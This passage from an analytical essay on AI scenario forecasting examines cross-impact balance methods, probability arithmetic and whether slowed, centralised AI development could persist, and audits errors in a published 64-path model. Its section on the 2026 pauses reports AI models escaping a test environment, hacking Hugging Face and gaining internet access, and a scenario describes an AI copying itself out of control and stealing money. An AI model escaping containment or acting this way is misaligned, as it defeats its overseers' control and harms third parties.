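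Under the worst-fitting-first rule, a panel could also reverse the forecast just by using bigger numbers for one dimension. Weimer-Jehle shows that multiplying all the scores acting on one dimension by the same positive number doesn't change the results, but his proof applies to changing everything at once, not to a rule that compares gaps between dimensions. Multiplying the scores acting on barriers by four leaves both consistent combinations unchanged. But in the constrained, centralised, low case, it raises the gap for barriers from 2 to 8, above the 6 for development. Barriers then change first, and the world ends up constrained and centralised with high barriers.

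Results from real expert scores also depend on the rule. *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain* (Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a model of population, income and education with 27 combinations. When all three dimensions could change at once, 15 starting points led to low population, high income and high education, and eight led to a cycle. No starting point except the poverty trap itself (high population, low income and low education) led to the trap. When the dimensions changed one at a time in a fixed order, the cycle disappeared and six starting points led to the trap. If the number of starting points were used to measure danger, the trap would appear six times as dangerous under the second rule.

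Weights are therefore a poor basis for forecasts, but the list of consistent combinations is the same under all four rules. Schweizer and colleagues note that users traditionally treat the choice of rule as secondary, because they use updating to find consistent combinations and do not expect it to reproduce how a real system behaves.

They also warn against updating dimensions that cannot be reversed. A technological breakthrough may have happened in one combination but not in the next, which makes no sense as history. AI forecasting models have many such dimensions. For example, once a developer publishes a powerful model's weights and others copy them, the developer cannot take the copies back. An update could still switch the weights from "available" to "not available" if that state had more support, so the modeller would have to forbid the change explicitly.

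### Passing through a combination or ending in it

A combination that fails the test may still matter, because the world can pass through it. Its visit probability is the chance that the world is in it at any time in the forecast period. Its endpoint probability is the chance that the world is in it at the end. If the world enters a combination with probability V, a share s of such worlds stay in it each year, and none that leave return, the probability of still being there t years after entry is

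V × sᵗ

Suppose that 20% of worlds enter constrained progress with centralised development in the same year, and half of those still in it leave each year. After five years, about 0.6% of all worlds remain in it (0.20 × 0.5⁵ = 0.00625). If the forecast ends then, the same belief about the future gives the combination a visit probability of 20% and an endpoint probability of 0.6%.

When worlds enter the combination matters as much as how quickly they leave it. If 2% of worlds enter in each of ten years, the visit probability is again 20%, but about 4% are in the combination at the end of the tenth year, because some arrived only recently. If a modeller reports only endpoints, the probability reported for a temporary state will therefore depend on when the forecast stops.

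*Convergence Patterns* gave its constrained, centralised path a probability of 2.1% and called it temporary, without specifying whether this was the probability of being on the path at the endpoint or of ever visiting it. If 2.1% were the endpoint probability, all entries came five years earlier, and half the cases on the path left each year, the visit probability would be 67%. With the same exit rate but entries spread evenly over ten years, it would be about 10%. If 2.1% were the visit probability, the path would be a rare event. These readings would call for very different preparations.

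Worlds in the pair may also leave it at different rates. Suppose 10% of all worlds enter the pair with high barriers and 5% of these leave each year, while another 10% enter with low barriers and half leave each year. After five years, about 8% of all worlds are still in the pair, nearly all with high barriers. A modeller who applied the average leaving rate of 27.5% to both groups would get only 4%. If barriers matter as much as this example assumes, leaving them out halves the forecast share of worlds still in the pair.

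Cross-impact balance can suggest that the low-barrier version is less stable than the high-barrier one, but it cannot supply these yearly rates. Estimating how long rivals take to catch up requires other evidence.

### Scores based on opinion

The scores are opinions, and a different opinion can reverse the result. In the example, centralisation and high barriers slow progress by weakening competition. Another modeller might argue that they speed it up, because one large developer can pool computing power and talent. If only the effects on pace are reversed, fast progress becomes stable with centralised development and high barriers, and constrained progress becomes stable with distributed development and low barriers. No combination of constrained progress and centralised development is then stable. The original scores made every combination of fast progress and centralised development unstable,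 which many people who expect a runaway leader would reject. Both results depend on a judgement about the effect of competition, which nobody has measured.

Experts may also have no view on a score. Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) applies the method to interlocking global crises, with 11 dimensions and 45 states. In that model, a zero can mean that the team judged there was little or no influence, that opposing influences largely cancelled out, or that the effect was too uncertain to judge. Entering zero for an uncertain effect can distort a result. If a panel cannot tell whether slow progress erodes centralisation and enters zero instead of −1, support for centralisation with high barriers rises from +1 to +2, so the panel's uncertainty makes the combination look more stable.

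Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026), in *Beyond Consistent Scenarios*, point out that the scores are ordinal: a 2 is stronger than a 1, but nobody has shown that it is twice as strong. Adding the scores assumes equal spacing. This assumption doesn't affect the three-dimension example, where each dimension receives only one weak and one strong influence, so the strong one wins at any spacing. In larger models, the spacing can change the result. If two weak influences oppose one strong one, scoring weak influences as 1 and strong ones as 2 gives a tie. Scores of 1 and 3 favour the strong influence, while scores of 2 and 3 favour the two weak ones, although the experts' ranking is the same each time.

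Defenders of the method reply that it at least lets others see and change these judgements. Modellers can also vary the scores at random and check how often a combination stays consistent. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, do this for Germany's energy transition. Each score has a confidence level from 1 to 5, which determines how widely the simulation varies it. The standard deviation ranges from 0.2 for the most confident judgements to 1.5 for the least, and grows to one and a half times its initial size by 2050. Ross and Ross define a scenario's robustness as the share of runs in which it remains consistent when random shocks disturb the scores.

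If each score in the three-dimension example varies independently according to a normal distribution, with opposite scores still mirrored, the stable, constrained combination remains consistent in nearly all runs at a standard deviation of 0.2, in about 85% at 0.5 and in about 43% at 1.5. A panel with little confidence in its scores should therefore not describe the combination as stable. The 43% is the share of possible score tables in which the combination is consistent, not the probability that it will occur.

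Varying the scores only helps if the starting values are credible. Ross and Ross had a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play all five experts on their panel and fill in a table of 1,890 scores, covering 15 dimensions with three states each. The low cost makes it practical to rerun the exercise with other dimensions or instructions. But the five sets of judgements are not independent, because they come from one model, and the confidence stated with them reflects that model's own uncertainty. Other modellers collect judgements from more people instead. For example, *A methodology for consistent scenario construction through novel crowdsourcing* (Thompson, 2026) used crowdsourced judgements to build scenarios for the adoption of AI in higher education.

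Random variation in the scores can also reveal futures that the central scores miss. Ross (2026) returned to the same energy data in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, running 500 simulations with a new random score table for each period. Fourteen runs (2.8%) ended in high emissions, compared with none or almost none in his other sets of runs. He cautions that the 2.8% is not a validated tail probability and that the sets differed in several ways at once. Random variation also cannot reveal the effect of a dimension that the model lacks. In the AI example, varying the scores for pace and development would not have shown that barriers mattered if the modeller had left them out.

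### Update steps and calendar time

Ross and colleagues argue against reading update steps as years, although the steps look like a history. If every dimension changes at each step, all of them are assumed to have the same reaction time, and the apparent order of events comes from the procedure. They also argue that experts who score the direction and rough strength of an influence have not estimated how fast it works.

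Some modellers nevertheless attach dates to combinations. In the multi-period version of the method, each period starts from the previous period's combination, which the model then updates. Ross changes the worst-fitting dimension first and limits the number of changes per period, so a period can end with the combination still inconsistent. In one set of runs, an average of 43% of periods ended this way. The method can therefore include temporary states that a list of consistent combinations leaves out. But the percentage depends on the limit he chose, and he describes such runs as structured expert judgement, suited to exploration and stress tests. He considers it inadmissible to present them as an analysis of how a real system adjusts.

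Ross and colleagues propose studying change without update steps, by calculating how strong a push would move the network of influences from one consistent combination to another. In the energy model, moving from an intermediate future to a net-zero one takes a push of 4.82, about 14% stronger than the 4.22 needed to move back. An AI modeller could use the same method to ask whether a centralised, constrained world is harder to break up than to create.

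However, these figures measure how strongly a combination resists disturbance, not how long it would last. The time units don't correspond to calendar years, and the calculation assumes that the network responds the same way far from the starting combination as it does close to it. The calculation also rescales the scores so that every disturbance eventually dies away. The robustness test rescales its random score tables in the same way, so all 10,000 were bound to turn out stable. That result is not evidence that energy systems or AI development would settle down.

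### Variants that use probabilities

Cross-impact scoring originally used probabilities. Roponen and Salo, in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, trace it to a game that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer created in the 1960s for an American aluminium company. Each card named an uncertain event and gave its probability. Players rolled a die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to see how the probabilities of other events changed. Cross-impact balance dropped the probabilities, which made it easier to use, but its results can't be used directly in a risk analysis.

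Schweizer and colleagues put probabilities back into the updating by using a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next combination depends only on the present one. If a combination has probability p of staying the same for another step, it lasts 1/(1 − p) steps on average. They call a combination stable if p is at least 0.95, which means it lasts an average of 20 steps or more.

The results again depend on the rule. High population with medium income and medium education was consistent under the ordinary method, but its probability of lasting another step ranged from 0.17 to 0.6 across the four random rules tested, an average stay of 1.2 to 2.5 steps. Under the rule that changed combinations most readily, no combination was stable, and even low population with high income and high education had only a 0.15 chance of lasting another step. Random updating therefore weakens the one result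 that held under all the fixed rules. But it also gives modellers a measure of persistence that they could compare with evidence, if they first decide how long a step lasts.

Roponen and Salo replace the scores with quantities that have a definite meaning. Their cross-impact multiplier for event a given event b is

C = P(a | b) / P(a)

or how many times more likely a becomes once we know that b occurs. Suppose the probability of centralised development is 40% and the probability of constrained progress is 30%. A multiplier of 0.5 means that centralisation has a probability of only 20% in constrained worlds, so the two occur together with a probability of 6%, compared with 12% if they were independent. Experts can argue about whether 0.5 is right, and evidence could in principle correct them, whereas a score of −1 has no such test.

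With more dimensions, the experts' multipliers may conflict, so Roponen and Salo use optimisation to give every combination a probability, fitting the judgements as closely as possible. They applied the method to the effects of 3D printing on the Finnish Defence Forces. It always produces the same probabilities from the same judgements, while a simulation needs very many runs to estimate the probabilities of rare combinations.

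Learning that b happened can make a more likely even if b came after a, so the multiplier does not specify their order. A 6% probability for constrained progress with centralised development could therefore refer to the last day of the forecast or to any time before it, depending on how the modeller defines the outcomes. Roponen and Salo allow a dimension to record when an event occurs. A modeller could use one dimension for the year the combination begins and another for the year it ends, then calculate both the visit probability and the endpoint probability from the same judgements.

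## Constrained progress with centralised development

In the three-dimension example, which used invented scores, constrained progress with centralised development lasted when barriers to entry were high and broke down when they were low. Evidence about rivals, chips, laws and treaties can replace some of those scores, but modellers first need to define "constrained" and "centralised" more clearly, because they use each word for several different situations.

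### Several meanings of "constrained" and "centralised"

Progress can slow because developers reach a technical limit, because chips, electricity or money run short, because a government restricts developers, or because they agree to hold back. A technical limit stops everyone who uses the same methods. A shortage hurts developers less if they have their own supplies. A law applies only where a government can enforce it, and a voluntary pause slows only the developers that take part.

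Modellers also have to decide whose progress they are measuring. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of CFG's scenarios. In one, the US and China stop companies from releasing more capable models but let them keep building such models internally. Progress then speeds up inside the companies, although customers see it stop.

"Centralised" can mean control by one firm, a few firms, a state or an international project. CFG defines it as having a single dominant actor rather than several competing ones. CFG's "Big AI" scenario is about power concentrating in a few hands, but a strict reading of this definition would make it decentralised, because three American companies share about 85% of the global market for advanced AI.

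The answer can also differ between parts of the industry. *Who Will Make Money on AI*, a paper on commercial incentives and US national security, distinguishes between chips and data centres, the large "foundation" models that run on them, and the applications that firms build on those models. Many companies could develop models while all depending on one chip supplier.

Four causes of slow progress and four kinds of control give sixteen combinations. The anonymous 64-path model covers them all with a single figure of 2.1%.

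### How rivals could catch up

A leader's advantage shrinks only if its followers move faster than it does. If the lead is L months of progress at the normal pace, the followers close it in

L / (f − g) months

where f is the followers' pace and g the leader's, both as fractions of the normal pace. With a 12-month lead, followers at the normal pace catch a leader that has stopped in 12 months, and one that has slowed to half pace in 24. If a shortage slows everyone to half pace, they never catch up.

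Followers can be faster because copying is usually easier than discovering. They can hire the leader's staff, read its papers and study its products. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published a plan for slowing AI. A commenter on the announcement argues that most advances in AI spread because researchers shared them freely, and gives the example of Google's paper on the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success. The commenter admits to knowing little about the history of AI, and one paper doesn't show that companies will keep publishing.

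A follower that only copies cannot overtake the leader, and it has less to copy when the leader slows down, but it can still weaken the leader's position. Suppose a follower reproduces every advance 12 months later. If the leader halves its pace, the follower stays 12 months behind, but the gap between their systems' capabilities halves. Customers then have less reason to pay extra for the leader's product.

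Falling costs also let in rivals with less money. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the AI Futures Project's plan, makes the point that chips and algorithms improve every year, so a system that needs a city-sized data centre today may later need only academic-grade hardware. If a given capability costs C now and the cost falls by a factor of k each year, a rival with budget B can afford it after

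ln(C / B) / ln(k) years

Suppose the capability costs $10 billion and the rival has $100 million. The rival waits two years if costs fall tenfold each year, about four if they fall threefold, and more than eleven if they fall by a factor of 1.5. The length of the wait therefore depends on what causes the slowdown. A shortage of training data might leave engineers free to make existing models cheaper, which would help rivals. A chip shortage could slow both frontier progress and the fall in costs, which would protect the leader for longer.

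Restraint is also hard to maintain when others gain by breaking it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company and country as being under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, know this pressure at first hand, but they also had a reason to stress it because they were asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI.

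The combination of constrained progress and centralised development ends if a rival catches up, which spreads development, or if the leader abandons restraint, which speeds up progress. Either change can happen without the other. If each has an independent 20% chance of happening in any year, the combination has a 64% chance of lasting one year and about an 11% chance of lasting five. A modeller who thinks each change is unlikely in a given year should still expect the combination to be fairly short-lived.

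### What could keep rivals out

A stolen or published method is of limited use to a developer that lacks the computers to run it. In CFG's "Arms Race" scenario, China steals American model weights and catches up by June 2027, but has trouble running the models efficiently on its own hardware. By 2028 it is falling behind again, partly because its infrastructure is weaker and partly because it lacks unwritten know-how.

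*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the US has about 75% of global AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. It warns that mid-sized economies probably face insurmountable barriers, but argues that a partnership of such countries could build frontier models. If so, the barriers depend partly on whether these countries pool their resources. National shares are a poor guide to how much capacity a single firm controls, because the American capacity is divided among many companies.

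An incumbent may have little reason to hurry. Suppose a monopolist earns $80 billion a year and would earn $100 billion with a better system. Building it adds only $20 billion a year, because the new product replaces the old one. For an entrant with no existing business, all earnings from the better system would be new. But if the monopolist expects the entrant to succeed, it stands to lose its $80 billion and has a strong reason to race. The incentive to go slowly therefore depends on barriers that already keep rivals out.

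Such barriers can fall and rise again, as happened with the American telephone company AT&T. After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the market. AT&T regained its dominance and ran most of the country's telephone service for decades, under government regulation, until an antitrust settlement broke it up in 1984. Its laboratories invented the transistor during that time, so the monopoly did not halt technical progress. The comparison with AI is loose, because a rival had to lay its own wires to compete with AT&T, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.

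Regulation can slow progress and keep new developers out at the same time. Testing and audits usually take a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's. A licence that costs $50 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a firm with $50 billion in revenue, but costs 2.5 times the entire revenue of a firm with $20 million. A government could therefore both slow and centralise development by accident, with a rule meant only as a safety measure.

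### The pair in CFG's scenarios

Three of CFG's five scenarios combine some form of restraint with some form of concentration.

| Scenario and ending | What slows progress | Who controls the most advanced AI | Where the story stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau: A Bright Winter | Lack of data, failed scaling, loss of funding | The biggest firms survive, but open models keep prices low | 2029, with AI cheap and widely available |
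| Plateau: Decentralised Mayhem | The same limits, until a breakthrough in 2027 | Anyone can download a powerful model, until governments ban new ones | 2029, with small firms paying closed providers for cyber defence |
| Big AI: The Agent Economy | Little | Three American companies | 2029, with AI doing about 40% of US cognitive work |
| Big AI: Silicon Blackmail | The companies' focus on products | Three American companies | 2029, with governments afraid to regulate them |
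| Diplomacy: Licensed Utopia | A treaty limit on capability | A few licensed firms | Late 2032, about a year after licensing begins |
| Diplomacy: Unstable Pause | A ban on releases, though not on internal work | American and Chinese companies | Mid-2031, as both governments begin to relax the ban |

In the Plateau, a hard technical limit makes development less centralised. Companies cannot make models much smarter, so they make them smaller and cheaper, and some publish older or smaller versions. A slowdown can also centralise development, as in A Bright Winter, where investors pull out, start-ups close or turn to consulting, and only the biggest companies can survive the slump.

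Decentralised Mayhem starts with a breakthrough by one company. Rivals hire its researchers, and within four months another company publishes an open model that matches the breakthrough. Criminals use altered copies of the open model for a wave of cyberattacks. The US, the EU and China respond by banning the open publication of large models, and closed providers take over the market for defence. Development spreads and then partly concentrates again within about a year.

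Big AI explains better how a few firms might hold on to their position. Researchers who change jobs spread secrets among the leading companies, but outsiders still lack the chips, cloud services, user data and distribution to compete. By mid-2027 the three companies have shifted their priority from raw capability to products and user engagement. Until then, however, AI agents had made research and development 50% faster than in 2024. In The Agent Economy, the agents keep improving rapidly and robots spread into warehouses and shops. Only Silicon Blackmail is a plausible example of constrained progress with centralised development, but it focuses on the companies' political power, with little on whether their AI is still improving.

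In Diplomacy, an AI system copies itself out of its developer's control and steals about $140,000, which frightens governments into cooperating. Under Licensed Utopia, the governments agree on a capability limit, which they review every year and can raise by supermajority. Licensed firms pay a fee and a 25% tax, and accept audits and inspections. This arrangement comes close to lasting centralisation under a legal limit, but the governments raise the limit after one year, and global growth then reaches 7% a year. Progress is slow only compared with what the firms could have done without the treaty.

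The Unstable Pause has a ban on releases but no working way to verify a halt to internal research. In July 2031, a company persuades the US president to allow a twelve-month trial of its research agents, and China copies the decision within days. By then the ban has lasted a little over two years, but research has continued throughout, so the agreement has only hidden progress from the public.

These stories can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how often it would occur. They also end too early to show whether constrained progress and centralised development would last together, since licensing that survives its first year might still fail in its fifth.

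### A negotiated slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives the most detailed account of a slowdown by agreement. It presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040.

As Astral Codex Ten describes the plan, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies continue to train models under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the most gifted humans, and use it to work on making more advanced AI safe.

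Plan A is hard to classify as centralised or distributed. Two governments lead in controlling chips and permissions, but private companies still develop the models and must publish their research, which helps others catch up. In the discussion under *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, a Plan A co-author defends the plan by arguing that more companies in more countries would have frontier AI. On that view, Plan A combines constrained progress with distributed development, and only the power to set limits is centralised.

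Even the agreement's supporters expect it to decay. Astral Codex Ten compares it with the US-Russia START nuclear treaties, which lasted a few decades, and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. The post adds that either side could hide the remaining 1.5% of chips and might need somewhat more than a decade to build a decisive advantage with them. As hardware improves, dangerous AI would also need fewer chips, which would be easier to hide. The planners therefore want to finish their safety work within a decade or two. This world could still be in place at the end of a forecast that runs to 2036, but probably not at the end of one that runs to 2045.

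Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the Plan A agreement would become less stable the longer it lasted. Plan A restrains software while computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that every tenfold increase would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. If the agreement broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times (5²) faster than without the extra computers. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 625 times (5⁴) faster. A country that cheated could also start using every published algorithm that the agreement had banned. Meanwhile, more companies and countries would acquire the means to cheat.

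If this is right, a constant yearly chance of leaving the pair is the wrong assumption. Suppose the chance of collapse is 2% in the first year and rises by two percentage points each year. About 31% of such agreements would survive ten years, compared with 82% if the chance stayed at 2%. A modeller who judged the agreement by its first few years would greatly overestimate its chance of lasting.

Plan A would deter cheating by letting each side destroy the other's computers. Each country would put its data centres within the other's reach, the US in Mongolia and China in Canada. Chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending encrypted permission. Forethought doubts that either country could detect cheating quickly enough, or would carry out the threat if it did. By 2040, China would have a little over half as much computing power as the US. After mutual destruction, each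 would be left with what it had kept in storage, and China would have only a tenth as much as the US, so punishing an American violation would weaken China's own position.

*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* raises the further problem of what counts as a violation. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments might have to rely on experts who disagree to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous. It also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they escalate to mutual destruction. The plan's author replies that even a loose arrangement would be better than the current situation, and invites better proposals. That is a reasonable defence of trying the plan, but it doesn't show that the arrangement would last.

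The United States and China might never sign a deal. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the United States would reject a deal attractive to China, with shared algorithms and time to catch up, while China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. His argument is about how likely this pair of conditions is to arise, whereas Forethought's is mostly about how long it would last.

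Forethought leans towards the opposite design, at least at first, which would limit computing power and let software improve slowly. A cheat would then have less hardware to exploit, and governments could add chips later more easily than they could destroy them. The main drawbacks are that software leaks more easily to secret projects and that AI which improves through software may be harder to make safe. A contributor to the project made a similar proposal in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement and guessed that heavy limits on computing power could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, though nobody has tested either design.

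### The pauses of 2026

Developers paused some of their work in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, Fortune reported in August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It kept its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, on hold for longer but continued smaller training. OpenAI later said its stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

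*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs publicly endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Endorsing a slowdown is easier than agreeing to a joint pause, however, and the companies that later paused each decided to do so on their own.

In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so a rival that relied on the announcement would have learned of it three weeks late. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research, which had found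 weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, said they had not verified its fixes. To match one another's restraint, companies will need faster and better checks than these.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training the company's next flagship model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. The delay did not follow an accident. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Amodei called for legislation because he thought voluntary measures could not secure wide compliance.

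By early December, the US government had an accord with six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists its milestones as an external auditor by the end of December, and a board review and minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. These milestones concern supervision, and none of them limits how fast a company may develop AI.

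These events disprove the claim that a leading developer would never hold back in a competitive market. They are much weaker evidence about whether a leader would lose its position by doing so. Eleven days is about 3% of a one-year lead, and six weeks is about 12%. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead, but the companies kept doing other research, so the real loss would be smaller. A pause would test the catch-up argument only if it lasted about as long as the leader's advantage and outsiders measured the gap before and after it.

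Several strong companies were competing during the pauses, and most frontier work continued somewhere, so the pauses were also not an example of one dominant developer in a slow-moving field. A modeller can use them as evidence that short, partial pauses happen, but not to estimate how often a slowdown would last five years.

### When the pair passes and when it lasts

Constrained progress and centralised development are least likely to last together if a single firm slows down voluntarily while capable rivals keep working. They are most likely to last if a few firms already control scarce chips and a government's licensing rules also keep newcomers out. In that case, shortages and regulation slow the followers at least as much as the leaders, and the leaders can earn good profits without racing. An agreement between states falls in between, because much depends on inspection and on how much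 a party could gain by cheating.

| Cause of slow progress | The pair tends to pass if | The pair can last if |
|---|---|---|
| Technical limit | Rivals can copy existing systems and run them cheaply | Customers cannot easily leave the leading firm |
| Scarce chips or power | New suppliers appear, or smaller countries pool their resources | The leader keeps first claim on supplies |
| Licensing | Unlicensed developers can work in another country | Other major countries enforce similar rules, and entry stays expensive |
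| Agreement between states | Cheating brings a decisive advantage before anyone can respond | Inspectors detect cheating early, and the parties can settle disputes |
| Voluntary pause | Rivals keep working for longer than the leader's advantage lasts | Rivals pause too, or the pause is short compared with the lead |

These conditions can change during the forecast period. A new chip factory could end a shortage that had protected the leader for five years, and an election could bring in a government that stops enforcing a treaty.

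## Putting a probability on a path judged inconsistent

A forecaster whose model keeps the combination of constrained progress and centralised development has to assign it a probability. Most modellers start by estimating the probability of each state separately, because experts find single questions easier to answer. Those estimates narrow down the probability of the combination much less than they seem to.

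### What the separate probabilities allow

*The Six Hypotheses*, a chapter of the anonymous book *AI Futures*, gives constrained progress a probability of 8.9% and centralised development a probability of 77.9%. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.089 × 0.779, or 6.9%. This calculation assumes that centralised development is as likely when progress is slow as when it is fast, an assumption that modellers who call the pair inconsistent reject.

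Without it, the two figures only set limits. If p and q are the probabilities of the two states, then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

The pair cannot be more likely than the rarer of its two states, so the upper limit is 8.9%. The lower limit is above zero only if the two states' probabilities add up to more than 100%, because the states must then overlap. Here the probabilities add up to 86.8%, so the pair could have any probability from 0 to 8.9%.

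| Combination | Never together | Independent | Constrained worlds always centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, centralised | 0% | 6.9% | 8.9% |
| Constrained, distributed | 8.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Fast, centralised | 77.9% | 71.0% | 69.0% |
| Fast, distributed | 13.2% | 20.1% | 22.1% |

All three columns are consistent with both original figures, so better estimates of how often progress is slow, or how often development is centralised, would not settle the dispute about the pair.

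The missing quantity is a conditional probability: how often development is centralised *given* constrained progress. If experts put it at 30%, the pair has a probability of 0.089 × 0.30, or 2.7%. Longer paths work the same way, with each factor conditional on all the earlier ones:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

This formula is exact even when the states depend strongly on one another. But it gives the probability of only one route, and a combination of states may have several. Suppose that barriers to entry are high in 40% of slow worlds, and that development is centralised in 60% of slow worlds with high barriers but only 10% of those with low barriers. The high-barrier route then has a probability of 2.1% and the low-barrier route 0.5%. A modeller who counted only the high-barrier route would leave out a fifth of the probability that a world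 is both slow and centralised.

### Checking the 64-path model

*AI Futures* publishes enough of its numbers for a reader to test them against these rules. It claims 1.3 billion simulations, calculated as 64 paths × 26 years × 5,000 random draws × 4 versions of the model, but that product is 33,280,000. Running 1.3 billion simulations would not have made the forecasts more reliable, because extra draws cannot correct a mistake in the inputs.

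Many of the six-letter codes do not match the descriptions beside them. *All 64 Scenarios Detailed* lists ABBABB as the most likely path, at 11.59%. Its last letter means authoritarian governance, but the description says democratic institutions adapt successfully. The third most likely path, ABBABA, has the letter for centralised development, but its description is of distributed development. A few codes end in M or P, which are not in the key.

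The probability given for the top path matches its code. Multiplying the six separate probabilities gives 11.3% for ABBABB as coded and 6.4% for a democratic version. A reader who relied on the path's description would therefore mistake a forecast of authoritarian rule for one of democracy.

The disagreement between the codes and the descriptions also affects the pairing of constrained progress with centralised development. According to the codes, four of the paths listed individually in the appendix contain this pair, and they total 8.0%. According to the descriptions, only three do, even counting the "complete failure" path as centralised, and they total 5.2%.

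The probabilities for slow progress as a whole have a more serious problem. The appendix lists four core paths in its slow-progress group, with probabilities of 3.45%, 3.12%, 2.89% and 1.65%. These total 11.1%, but the book puts all slow progress at 8.9%. Six more of the listed paths have the letter for slow progress, which brings the total to just over 21%. The appendix gives the whole group 27%. A part cannot be more likely than the whole, so these probabilities are incoherent unless they refer to different things.

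The book's causal adjustments don't seem to explain the gap, even if 8.9% is the figure before them and the path probabilities came after. *Causal Network Model* lists 22 links between states, each with a strength, such as 0.15 for slow progress promoting distributed development. None of these links leads into the pace of progress, so applying them should leave slow progress at 8.9%. The chapter also describes a loop in which risks trigger regulation and regulation slows progress. That loop could raise the figure, but it isn't in the list of links. *Probability Distributions*, which reports the simulation results, gives fast progress an average of 91.1%, which still leaves 8.9% for slow progress.

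Nobody can rerun the adjustment from the published code, because the causal step in *Computational Details* is empty. One plausible version multiplies each path's independent probability by 1 plus the strength of every link whose two states it contains, then rescales all the paths to total 100%. With the listed strengths, this *lowers* the probability of slow progress to about 8.2%.

The listed slow paths already total more than slow progress could reach even under unrealistically generous assumptions. If every slow path received all three of the boosts that slow progress can give, and no fast path received any from fast progress, slow progress would have a probability of 13.6%. Doubling the strengths and capping them at 0.4, as in the book's most extreme model, would raise it to 18.1%.

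Three other explanations also fail:

- The figures might refer to different years. But in *Monte Carlo Results*, the slow-progress group has a probability of 29% in 2025 and 27% in 2050, and it never comes near 8.9% in between.
- The 8.9% might cover only technical barriers, while the paths also include deliberate restraint. But *The Six Hypotheses* counts regulatory restrictions as evidence for the 8.9% state, and the appendix uses the same letter for deliberate limits on AI.
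- The 8.9% is uncertain, and the book's 95% interval for slow progress runs up to 24.9%. But the slow paths must add up to the probability of slow progress in every simulation run, so their averages must add up to its average.

The published figures therefore contain a large error. The eighth-ranked path, BAABAA, has a published probability of 3.45%, but its six separate probabilities multiply to 0.03%. The adjustment described above would lower that product slightly, not raise it a hundredfold.

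*Computational Details* includes a test that all path probabilities add up to 1, and *Monte Carlo Results* reports that the model passed. This test cannot detect the error, because too much probability on slow paths can cancel out too little on fast ones. A modeller should also add up the probabilities of the paths that contain each state and compare the total with that state's own probability. With six two-way dimensions, this takes six sums.

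### Small numbers from long chains

A path can have a very low probability even when its states don't conflict. With 64 paths, the average is only 1.6%. *All 64 Scenarios Detailed* gives the path where everything goes well a probability of 0.98% and attributes this low figure to internal tensions. But the six separate probabilities multiply to 0.48%, so the higher published figure implies that the good outcomes make one another more likely. The path is unlikely mainly because most of its states are unlikely on their own.

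In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) built a longer chain for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn nearly all valuable tasks and do them at roughly human cost or less. They took this to mean AI already in use on a large scale. They estimated probabilities for ten steps, each conditional on the earlier ones.

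| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
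| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

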